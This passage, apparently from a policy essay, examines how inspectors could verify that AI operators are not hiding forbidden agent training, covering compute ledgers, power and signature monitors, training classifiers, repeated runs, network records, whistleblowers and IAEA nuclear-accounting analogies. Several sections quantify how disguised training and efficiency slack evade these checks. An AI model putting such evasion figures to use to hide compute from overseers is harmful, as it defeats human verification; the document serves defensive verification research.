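A full research ledger would be valuable to a competitor because it would list which models a company was building on, what tasks it was using for training and how many chips it had committed to each idea. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry about trade secrets and want rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. The problem is worse between governments. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure,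 and they consider this trade-off the central political challenge for some agreements.

Sealed records would partly address this objection. The operator keeps the ledger, the regulator holds only fingerprints of it, and the inspector opens a limited number of entries. A leak from the inspector's office would expose only those entries, not the whole research programme.

Special hardware could reveal even less. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can observe and report on the chip's work. The second processors could combine their reports into a statement that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides verify a shared data centre and run confidential checks there. Either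 approach would take years to develop, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure and to handle only simpler rules. A limit on FLOP also wouldn't distinguish a tool from an agent. A person or trusted program would still have to examine the model or its training environment to do that, and secrecy is a serious objection to such an examination, though a weak one to disclosing records of spare chips and repairs.

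Paperwork for small experiments is easier to reduce. A size cut-off would relieve most researchers, because small jobs make up most of a research cluster's log but little of its GPU time. Shavit considers exempting some chips from monitoring for education and small-scale research, but any assurance would cover only the remaining chips. In the example fleet, exempting 1% of the chips would add 21.6 million chip-hours to the unexplained remainder. It would be better to exempt small jobs from the written fields and let software keep recording the other fields.

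The cut-off should apply to jobs grouped by project and starting model, not to each job alone. Suppose a team had to write a description only after such a group had used 100,000 chip-hours, slightly less than Olmo 3.1 used in its final 21 days. The research half of the example fleet has 1.08 billion chip-hours in a quarter, so at most 10,800 groups could reach the cut-off. At half an hour per description, a company with a million chips would need at most about ten people working full time. O'Gara and colleagues would focus on the few largest developers, which would spare start-ups and universities.

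Sampling also reduces the inspector's work. With the random copies of chip memory that Shavit proposes, an inspector would need to examine about 770 chips a year at an operator with 100,000 chips to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the number rises to 24,300. These figures assume that chips run at their theoretical peak. At 10% MFU, the same run would occupy ten times as many chips, so about a tenth of the inspections would be enough.

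It is harder to judge how much a ledger would discourage research. Someone with an odd idea may not want to explain it to a regulator before trying it, and may drop it or describe it too broadly to be useful. There is at least a precedent for writing down intentions. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, describes the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on 1,024 GPUs. The "final" run was restarted several times with different settings, and the course notes report that the team recorded the intent behind each experiment to give later decisions context. However, the researchers kept that logbook for their own benefit, and people may write less freely when an inspector could read their entries.

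The rules can limit the damage by requiring facts instead of justifications. A researcher could enter the starting model and the training environment, leave the purpose as "not yet known", and add a note if the project grows or changes direction. Nobody would have to publish code. A developer could still describe a large project only as "general research", but an inspector would then have to count its chip-hours as unexplained until the other fields, or the model itself, showed what the project had trained.

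## Checking the records against meters and repeated runs

An inspector can test whether a ledger entry is true by measuring the chips, repeating some of the declared work, or talking to the people who did it.

### Three methods of compute accounting

Baker and colleagues look for three signs that chips did more than their operator declared: the declared work takes longer than it should, the chips use more power than the work needs, or the pattern of their power draw doesn't fit the work. Each sign is the basis for a method of compute accounting.

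| Method | What the inspector measures | What the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours in which chips were active | Declared operations, converted to chip-hours at a high assumed MFU |
| Estimate operations from power | Operations, inferred from electricity use | Declared operations, plus an allowance for repeated arithmetic |
| Match physical signatures | Chip-hours in which chips were active | Chip-hours whose power pattern fits a verified workload |

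The efficiency method needs the least equipment. Its formula is

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)**

An H100 can do about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour at its peak. If a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the inspector assumes an MFU of 40%, the run accounts for 7.0 million chip-hours. The actual number of chip-hours depends on the MFU the developer reached.

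| MFU the developer reached | Chip-hours used | Difference from the 7.0 million explained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 million | 1.4 million to spare |
| 40% | 7.0 million | None |
| 30% | 9.4 million | 2.3 million unexplained |
| 10% | 28.1 million | 21.1 million unexplained |

The developer at 50% MFU could use its spare 1.4 million chip-hours for a dozen runs the size of Olmo 3.1's final 21 days, and the accounts would still balance. The developer at 30% has done nothing wrong but can't account for a quarter of its chip time. Baker and colleagues would set the assumed MFU high, so that no developer gains spare hours by being more efficient than the inspector assumed. If the inspector assumed 50%, the developer at 50% would have no spare hours, but the one at 30% would be unable to account for 3.7 million chip-hours.

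To narrow the error, the inspector could look at the MFU others have reached on similar work and clusters, or model the workload in detail. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping slow developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, but between rival states this would mean handing over technology. It seems more practical to rerun a sample of the work on the same kind of server and time it. A claim of 30% MFU is credible if the code reaches 31% in the rerun. If it reaches 45%, the developer has to explain the difference, for instance from its records of crashes and restarts.

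The last row of the table is the most worrying for a rule about agents, because an MFU of 10% is ordinary for reinforcement learning. An inspector who applied a pre-training figure would be unable to account for three-quarters of the chip-hours in an honest run. A separate figure for reinforcement learning would help, but published values range from 1% to 20%. If the inspector assumed 10% and the developer reached 20%, half of the 28.1 million chip-hours would be spare. For agent training, the formula is only a rough first check unless the inspector has measured the efficiency of that job.

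### Estimating operations from power

Chips often repeat arithmetic that the model needs only once. Every operation uses energy, so an operation count based on a power meter includes the repeats. If the inspector makes no allowance for them, a training run that repeats one operation in every four leaves 20% of its measured operations unexplained.

The energy used per operation also varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, and the values of the numbers themselves changed the energy used by a factor of almost two.

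From these measurements they calculated the maximum amount of hidden computation that a power reading could not rule out. With only the meter and a confirmed declaration, this limit was 116% of what the chip could do in the period. (It can exceed 100% because chips do more operations per second in shorter number formats than in the declared one.) The limit fell to 5.9% in the case most favourable to the inspector, which included being able to re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions.

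On the example fleet, 5.9% of peak capacity over 90 days is 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 45 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation takes the worst value for every uncertain quantity at once, so a real developer could presumably hide less. Even so, an inspector shouldn't rely on total energy to find a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Total energy can support another method, and it's much more useful for checking chips that are supposed to be idle.

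### Matching signatures

A signature is the detailed pattern of a chip's power draw over fractions of a second. Tom Kimpson, the first author of the power study, also used signatures to look for hidden training in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the patterns of an idle chip, a chip reading prompts and a chip writing answers, but had no examples of training to learn from. It raised an alarm for any other pattern. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

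An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing triggered it as reliably as training did, which suits an inspector who wants every chip-hour declared.

The method depends on recordings of all the permitted work. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the recordings, the software flagged every instance of it. A service that runs a few models for customers could supply the recordings. A research cluster that starts thousands of new jobs a day probably couldn't, and its monitors would raise alarms most of the time. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip.

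The inspector would have to supervise the recordings, because if the operator trains a model during them, the monitor can learn to accept hidden training. The recordings would also have to cover more than one day. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days.

The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that nothing happened. Neither the properly set-up monitor in the study nor a badly set-up one raised an alarm when the chip was writing answers as declared, but the first flagged all ordinary training and the second only 0.17% of it. An inspector should therefore run some known training on the chip from time to time and check that the alarm goes off.

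### Evidence that a chip was idle

An inspector can verify idleness more easily than work because there is only one state to recognize, and any substantial use of an idle chip should raise its power draw.

Meters on individual servers can reveal hidden work that a meter on the whole fleet could miss. Assuming a busy eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts and an idle one draws 2 kilowatts, the example fleet's servers would draw about 1,000 megawatts. If 10,000 supposedly idle chips were working, they would add 10 megawatts, or 1%, which normal variation in the rest of the fleet could easily mask. A meter on each of the servers involved would show power draw at five times the idle level.

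Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server. The meters would be in tamper-evident packaging and under camera surveillance. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the readings with the cooling equipment and the heat it removes. They could read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The example fleet would need 125,000 server meters. Metering each rack instead would be cheaper but less precise.

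An idle chip's power draw varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured 62.9 watts on an A100 before any program had started and 96.2 watts immediately after a heavy job, falling to 76.5 watts as the chip settled. An inspector who set the limit for idle power at the lowest figure would get false alarms after every job. If the limit were set at the highest figure, a slow meter could miss some light work. It would be better to set a baseline for each server and allow a higher reading briefly after each job.

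A faster sensor can do better. Kimpson's signature monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of watching an idle H200. At that rate, the example fleet's 518 million idle chip-hours would produce 62 million alarms in a quarter, far too many to investigate individually. But the alarms would be brief, because the monitor flagged only about 0.1% of the five-second windows. Across the fleet, that would amount to about 518,000 chip-hours, or 0.02% of the fleet's total chip-hours. The inspector should therefore add up the flagged time on each server and investigate only the servers where it accumulates.

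The 0.1% may be too low, because the same software flagged 9% of idle windows recorded the following day. A 9% rate across the fleet would leave 47 million chip-hours in doubt. Someone needs to repeat the test on many chips over several weeks before an inspector uses either figure.

### Telling training from other work

Software can try to classify what busy chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms, but such measurements have appeared since.

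Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were models answering requests and 185 were other work. The runs included 34 recordings of idle chips. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

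Its false-alarm rate was 3.06% for each 30-second window. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 306 of the 10,000 windows in only 83 chip-hours without training.

The rarer hidden training is, the less an inspector can trust an alarm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows contain hidden training. The software detected 98.9% of training windows, so it would flag about 99 of these, along with 303 of the 9,900 others. About a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If only ten windows contained hidden training, about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

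A classifier that misjudges a workload once will probably misjudge it again, so requiring several alarms in a row may not prevent false alarms. If the errors were independent, three in a row would happen only about three times in 100,000. Kimpson tried two published versions of another classifier on the same chip while it was only processing prompts. One labelled 2.4% of the windows as training and the other labelled all of them.

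Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) developed that classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also using a current probe on one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and the classifier separated training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it wasn't trained on. The inspector would own the probe, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if nobody can alter the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tamper-resistant hardware this requires doesn't exist yet.

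Both studies also tested training that the researchers had disguised, with weaker results. Against the hardest disguises, Rahman and Tajdari's software detected 43% to 87% of cases when it hadn't seen that kind of disguise before. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99% of cases for three kinds of disguise and 48% to 88% for a fourth, which an additional test raised to at least 98%. Nobody knows how well either system would do against an operator with more time and money than a small research team.

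In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, though, disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The same training would therefore need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, so a hidden run would take up more of the unexplained remainder.

Inspectors who also have readings from a meter at the wall should compare them with the chip's reported power, since the difference can add evidence. Rahman and Tajdari did this on one desktop computer, using a smart plug. The rest of the computer drew an average of 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguised work. The chip's own readings did not show this increase.

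These checks are most useful on servers that shouldn't be training anything, such as those that answer customers at night. They are of little use in a research cluster, where training is permitted.

### Repeating a sample of the work

An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, trains from the earlier one to the later one with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the later checkpoint the developer saved. For a service that answers requests, the inspector would repeat a random sample of them. Baker and colleagues would check many scientific simulations in the same way, from one saved state to the next.

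The computing time needed to repeat part of a run depends on the gap between checkpoints. In the hypothetical run R-0417, the developer saved a checkpoint about every 500 steps, and each step used 298 chip-hours. Repeating the steps between two checkpoints would take 149,000 chip-hours, 15% of the whole run, and would occupy 1,000 chips for six days. If the developer also saved a few pairs of checkpoints ten steps apart, at moments it couldn't predict, each check would take about 3,000 chip-hours.

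Neither side will want to repeat runs on the other's chips, because the developer's model could leak and the inspector could be shown a rigged result. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster, where the inspector supplies and guards the hardware and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

Repeated runs rarely match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding, and because programs draw random numbers. For models that only generate text, Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to an exact repeat and find a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers and repeating whole batches of requests. Training is harder to repeat exactly, so the inspector has to accept small differences and show that a false record would produce larger ones. Few experiments have tested this.

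A match alone also doesn't prove that the record is honest. One safeguard is to make the developer shuffle its training data in an order that neither side can choose, so it can't arrange the data to produce a convenient result. That doesn't work in most reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it learns. So repeating a sample currently gives the weakest assurance for the type of training that produces most agents. The inspector can still repeat some of the model's attempts at its tasks and check that they earn the recorded scores.

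Repeating part of a run is the best technical check for failed and abandoned runs. If the developer claims that a run became unstable at a certain step, the inspector can restart from the last good checkpoint and see whether the loss behaves as the log describes. A match confirms what work was done in the hours repeated, and the accounting formula then limits what else could have run in that time. The inspector also has to check that no stretch of work appears twice in the ledger, because a duplicate would pass every test of content while accounting for hours the work didn't use.

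### Recorded network traffic

Another source of evidence is the data that moves between machines. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes network taps that record this traffic. As with the ledger, the regulator would receive only fingerprints. The inspector would later choose random pieces of the recorded traffic, and a sealed facility would check them against a repeat of the declared work.

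In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device would make it difficult to send the results of hidden work out through the network. It wouldn't directly stop the work, and revealing a model that stayed inside would take additional taps on the internal network. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a similar approach and has the operator show, for randomly chosen outputs, that a permitted computation would have produced them.

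These records would work best for customer-facing services, since most of their traffic is requests and answers that someone can repeat. The records could confirm the token counts an inspector uses to estimate how many servers a service needed. Research traffic is more varied, and much more of it stays inside the building than enters or leaves.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting traffic as well as recording it. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to deliver text to customers but too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. This could make off-peak servers much less of a concern. It might restrict reinforcement learning less, because most of the chips in such a run can do without fast links.

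Mismatches will occur in any such system. As Cankaya notes, a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware error or a bug in the checking software. The agreement won't last if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, but it won't deter anyone if operators can blame every mismatch on a bug. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what the operator must disclose after a first mismatch and after a second.

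### What is ready to use

| Method | How far along it is | Slack it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Server power meters | Available, but not yet secured for inspections | Spare, unpowered and switched-off chips |
| Efficiency formula | Usable now, with large errors | Long declared runs, and the total for the fleet |
| Signature matching | Tested on one chip | Hot spares and off-peak servers |
| Training classifier | Tested on servers with up to eight chips | Off-peak servers that shouldn't be training |
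| Repeating a sample | Small experiments | Failed runs and the largest research jobs |
| Network records | Designs | Customer services |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Long established in other fields | Research, and the reasons behind failed runs |

Nobody has published a test of any of the technical methods against a hostile operator on a cluster of thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, though they thought greater access, such as visits to data centres, could often substitute for missing technology. Some equipment could be ready sooner. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya wants a complete system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for under 10% of the cost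 of the hardware it monitors.

The methods are most developed for the kinds of slack that matter least. An inspector could start metering spare servers fairly soon. Research and experiments could hide far more agent training, but checking them depends on repeated runs and on people.

### What staff know

Engineers who worked on a job can explain why someone started it, which a meter can't show, and they usually know whether a project described as a translation tool was turning into something else. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about undeclared work in a declared data centre: the researchers who did it, the researchers on a legitimate project that someone altered to hide it, the executives who ordered it, and the staff who manage the cluster. Large projects involve many such people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini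 models.

Interviews work best with specific questions. An inspector could separately ask three members of a team what a cancelled run had trained, why it stopped and which later project used its checkpoints, then compare their answers with the ledger. Honest staff can also clear up false alarms. An engineer may be able to explain in ten minutes why a job ran at 12% MFU, which an inspector would need days to work out from measurements.

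Whistleblowers can raise matters an inspector wouldn't think to ask about. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work. All relevant staff would visit the inspector's office regularly, for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Financial rewards are another option. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

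People are poor at estimating quantities, so a researcher may know that a colleague's project was larger than declared without knowing whether it used one million chip-hours or ten million. An operator could also restrict a forbidden project to a small, loyal group, which is why Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of interviews and whistleblowing unclear. Staff also can't report what they have misunderstood, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

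## How large an unexplained remainder to accept

Even with meters, repeated runs and interviews, an inspector can't account for every chip-hour and has to decide how many unexplained hours are too many. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar question for decades. When a plant that handles tonnes of plutonium seems to be a few kilograms short, they have to judge whether someone took the plutonium or the plant measured it badly.

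### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare the stock in a plant's books with the stock actually there. In its glossary of inspection terms, the IAEA (2022) calls the difference material unaccounted for:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

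If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end, it can't account for 10 kg.

For objects that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the unexplained remainder should be zero, and anything else needs investigation. Some remainder is normal for powders and liquids, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.3% at a plant that makes uranium fuel, 1% at one that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% in a waste store.

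Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would be dangerous. The IAEA's measure is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The 10 kg in the example exceeds this, although it is only 0.4% of the plutonium the plant handled.

### The shortfall at Tokai

The Tokai plant, north of Tokyo, began extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel in 1977. By January 2003 it had extracted 6,890 kg, 206 kg less than officials had estimated, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Dawn. The shortfall was just under 3%. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, put it at about 25 significant quantities.

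Officials first said that 94 kg had probably gone into waste water and that 29 kg had decayed into another element. That left 83 kg with only tentative explanations. Two months later they revised the breakdown to 106 kg in liquid waste, 29 kg lost to decay, 12 kg stuck in discarded fuel tubes and 59 kg still unexplained, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The revision cut the unexplained amount by three significant quantities and left more than seven. Lyman found it unclear how anyone could have arrived at such precise figures, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

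None of these accounts contains evidence that anyone took the plutonium, and the IAEA said it was confident that nobody had. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* describes a problem with how the plant had measured its waste. In 1996 Japan agreed to let inspectors sample the waste randomly, and by 1998 the results had shown differences from the operator's figures. The public learned of the shortfall about five years later.

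The estimate of how much plutonium the plant should have extracted was also weak, because engineers can't weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel and have to calculate it from the reactor's operation. An inspector who converts declared FLOP into chip-hours likewise compares a calculated amount with a measured one.

A given percentage error matters more at a bigger plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, that produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error there was 3 kg. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to handle about 7,500 kg a year, a 1% error would be 75 kg.

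The IAEA used to estimate the smallest loss that it could expect its accounts to reveal as

**smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × amount handled between stocktakes**

The 3.29 is twice 1.645. If the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors, a plant with no real loss will trigger it 5% of the time. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to trigger it 95% of the time. Lyman cites a 1990 calculation for Rokkasho by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Assuming a 1% error and one stocktake a year, Miller found that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. At Karlsruhe it would have been about 10 kg.

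The IAEA accepted that it couldn't detect the loss of 8 kg at such large plants, and for a time it used a looser goal based on what its measurements could detect. An agreement on AI chips may need a similar working target. It should state both the amount that inspectors can detect and the amount that matters, or the first may gradually replace the second.

### A limit in chip-hours

At 10% MFU, 21.6 million chip-hours (1% of the example fleet's quarterly total) is slightly too little for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but 1% of a 7-million-chip fleet's quarterly total is enough for five such runs. A percentage limit gets looser every time a developer buys chips, so a fixed number of chip-hours would be better.

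A limit set in chip-hours is stricter for large operators in percentage terms. Ten million chip-hours a quarter would be 4.6% of the total on a 100,000-chip fleet but only 0.07% on a 7-million-chip fleet. Large operators could object to this, but a forbidden agent is just as dangerous if it comes from a large fleet, and large operators can more easily afford good meters. The limit should cover all chips under common control, or an operator could gain extra allowances by dividing its fleet among subsidiaries.

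An operator also shouldn't be able to shrink the remainder by moving hours into a vaguer category. CNIC's *Data*, a note by a Japanese campaign group, describes this problem in Japan's plutonium figures for 2004, which showed a decrease of 13 kg from "internal processes". That category included transfers to waste, so readers couldn't tell how much of the decrease was unaccounted for.

### Candidates for a significant quantity

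Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figure of 8 kg was the same in 2022 as in 1990. AI agents have no such constant because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result, so the parties to an agreement would have to review its figure regularly.

Published proposals don't always give a figure. Scher and Thiergart refer only to an "agreed-upon threshold" for training compute. They concentrate on pre-training, and note that future agreements may have to cover post-training, which includes most agent training. Other sources suggest a wide range:

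| Candidate | Chip-hours | Share of the example fleet's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Final 21 days of Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning | 113,000 | 0.005% |
| "Large-scale" use as Baker and colleagues define it, taken as 2,000 chips for 60 days | 2.9 million | 0.13% |
| The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, at 20% MFU | 14 million | 0.65% |
| California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, at 20% MFU | 140 million | 6.5% |

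The table uses 20% MFU, the top of the published range for reinforcement learning, because an inspector shouldn't overlook an efficient run, which needs fewer hours.

The smallest candidate is probably too small for any inspector to enforce across a million chips. Baker and colleagues set their definition at thousands of chips partly because a much lower number would affect consumer hardware, since 100 high-end gaming GPUs have about the computing power of 33 H100s. California's threshold is too loose, because it would leave room for ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the EU's threshold is generous for this purpose, because it counts all the training behind a model, whereas a hidden run could start from a finished model. For a rule aimed at the most capable agents, 14 million chip-hours seems a reasonable upper limit, and 2.9 million would be a better goal once the methods improve.

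An agreement could also set more than one limit. The IAEA allows 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched, but 75 kg if it is low-enriched and would need more processing before use in a weapon. Similarly, the limit could be lower for a research cluster that already runs reinforcement learning than for spare servers scattered across a fleet.

The limit also needs a time period. A developer can stop a run at a checkpoint and continue it next quarter, so several small remainders can add up to a forbidden run. The IAEA keeps a cumulative total for the same reason. If the limit were 14 million chip-hours over any 12 months, the example fleet could leave only 0.16% of its time unexplained.

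A fast run causes the opposite problem. With 100,000 chips, 14 million chip-hours take less than six days, so inspectors who draw up a balance each quarter might discover the run only after it had finished. The IAEA plans its inspections around how quickly someone could turn a material into bomb parts, which it estimates would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors of AI chips would need to check the largest jobs while those jobs are running.

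### Random and shared errors

Suppose each of the example fleet's 125,000 servers has a meter that counts active chip-hours, and each meter's quarterly total is typically off by 5%, some too high and some too low. Most of these errors cancel:

**error in the total = error per meter × √(number of meters)**

A server with eight chips has 17,280 chip-hours in 90 days, so its meter's 5% error is about 864 chip-hours. For the whole fleet of 125,000 servers, the error is 864 × √125,000, or about 305,000 chip-hours, which is 0.014% of the total.

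If the factory instead calibrated every meter 1% too low, the total would be off by 21.6 million chip-hours, about 70 times as much. Adding more meters of the same kind wouldn't reduce this error. A wrong assumption about MFU is also a shared error, because it affects every run the inspector converts with it.

Inspectors at Karlsruhe encountered a shared error, one that taking more samples would not have reduced. Ehinger and Johnson report that the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed any plutonium in undissolved particles.

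The usual remedy is to measure something whose true value is known and correct for the difference. For AI chips, the inspector could run a job of known size on some of the operator's servers and compare the meter readings and the MFU with the expected values. Some shared error will remain. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of noticing 14 million missing chip-hours in a quarter needs a standard error below 4.3 million by the IAEA's old formula, or 0.2% of the fleet's total. The meters' random error is already far smaller than that, so most of the effort should go into calibration and estimating MFU.

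### Random checks

The balance can show that hours lack an explanation, but it can't show that an explanation is false. To find mislabelled work, the inspector has to pick declared chip-hours at random and check what the chips did. The formula for sampling research projects also works here, once it allows for checks that can miss. The chance of finding at least one mislabelled hour is

**1 − (1 − share mislabelled × chance a check reveals it)^checks**

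If 1% of labels are false, 300 perfect checks are again enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each check reveals a false label only half the time, the chance falls to about 78%, and the inspector needs nearly 600 checks to get back to 95%.

The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, which may be too optimistic. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the method can't recognize this developer's kind of hidden training at all. The chance of catching it is then half of 95%, or about 48%, and more checks with the same method will hardly raise it. Adding a second method that fails for different reasons would help more than doubling the number of checks.

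A smaller significant quantity requires more checks. If 14 million chip-hours are hidden in the research half of the example fleet in one quarter, 1.3% of that half's hours are mislabelled. The inspector then needs 230 perfect checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled hour. The same chance requires about 1,100 checks for 2.9 million hidden chip-hours, and nearly 29,000 for a hidden run the size of Olmo 3.1's final 21 days.

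Inspectors can also accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA commonly plans for 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the case. If a developer hid 14 million chip-hours, 54 checks would give a 50% chance of detection. Whether that would deter the developer depends on the penalty and how badly it wants the agent.

### Where the comparison fails

Plutonium persists, so inspectors can measure it again later. They remeasured the waste at Tokai decades after the plant began producing it. At a plutonium fuel factory on the same site, the unaccounted-for amount had reached about 69 kg by 1994, and the operator thought powder had stuck to the equipment. Lyman reports that the operator shut the factory down, cleaned out or replaced its sealed work cabinets at a cost of $100 million, and by November 1996 had reduced the amount to less than 10 kg.

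Inspectors can't measure a chip-hour after it has passed. Only logs, meter readings and trained models remain, and an operator can delete most of them. Repeating a run can confirm that the declared work would have produced the declared result, but it can't reveal hours that nobody recorded. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on evidence from the time of the work, and an agreement should require operators to keep it for at least as long as a dispute might last.

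A trained model is also easy to copy, unlike plutonium. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium can put it back under guard and weigh it to confirm that all of it is there, but if they find a forbidden model, they can't be sure that they have found every copy.

Chip inspectors have an easier job in one respect. Chips are countable items, like fuel assemblies, so the opening count plus deliveries, minus removals, should equal the closing count exactly. Measurement error can't explain a missing chip. The total number of chip-hours is then also known, and the only uncertainty is how the operator used them.

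### False alarms and missed violations

A more sensitive alarm catches more violations but also flags more honest operators. If inspectors check the compute accounts of five large developers every quarter, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off about once a year even if nobody cheats. At 1%, the rate the IAEA gives as an example, it will go off about once in five years, but a hidden run will have to be about a fifth larger than at 5% for the alarm to have a 95% chance of catching it.

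Random checks have the same problem. If honest work fails a check 1% of the time, because of a bug or a rounding difference, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch at an honest developer.

Lyman argued that inspectors should accept more false alarms in return for better detection, as people had accepted stricter airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That seems right if an alarm leads only to questions, but it is a poor argument for treating an alarm as proof, because falsely accusing a rival government could end the agreement. The inspector could ask questions at a low threshold and declare a violation only at a much higher one, with supporting evidence of another kind.

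An alarm can also reveal a real loss with an innocent cause. In 2005 the accountants at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, noticed a discrepancy caused by a leak of liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months, and several safety instruments weren't working properly.

Baker and colleagues list five responses to an ambiguous result, in roughly increasing order of severity. They don't say exactly when to use each one, so the conditions in the last column are only suggestions.

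| Response | What it involves | When it seems justified |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Questions to the operator, perhaps through a permanent joint commission | The remainder is over the limit, or a check fails |
| Focused investigation | More checks, interviews and analysis at the cluster in question | The answers don't explain the result |
| More intrusive access | More detailed test results, and in the end perhaps the code itself | The gap is still large enough for a forbidden run |
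| Precautionary pause | The operator turns off some or all of its chips | A forbidden run may be under way |
| Partial penalty | A reduced penalty, or one that applies with some probability | Ambiguous results keep recurring |

Suppose the example fleet ends a year with 40 million unexplained chip-hours and a limit of 14 million. The operator says one reinforcement learning project ran at an unusually low MFU. Repeating part of the work confirms this, which explains 18 million of the chip-hours. More checks on the cluster with the largest gap show that a team had logged 10 million chip-hours of data generation under the wrong project. The remaining 12 million are under the limit, so the inspector can close the case without asking to see any code. If 30 million had remained, the next step would have been more intrusive access.

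Each step needs a deadline. Lyman describes nuclear discrepancies that stayed unresolved for years or even decades because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations. Delay would do more harm with AI chips, since the records may disappear while the two sides argue. The first request for clarification should therefore also require the operator to keep every log and checkpoint from the period.

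Refusing to cooperate should count separately from the size of the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and the IAEA already treats denial of access and tampering with its equipment as possible anomalies. An operator that keeps poor records but lets inspectors in may only need time and help. An operator that deletes checkpoints after an inspector asks for them has broken the agreement, even if its chips were doing permitted work.
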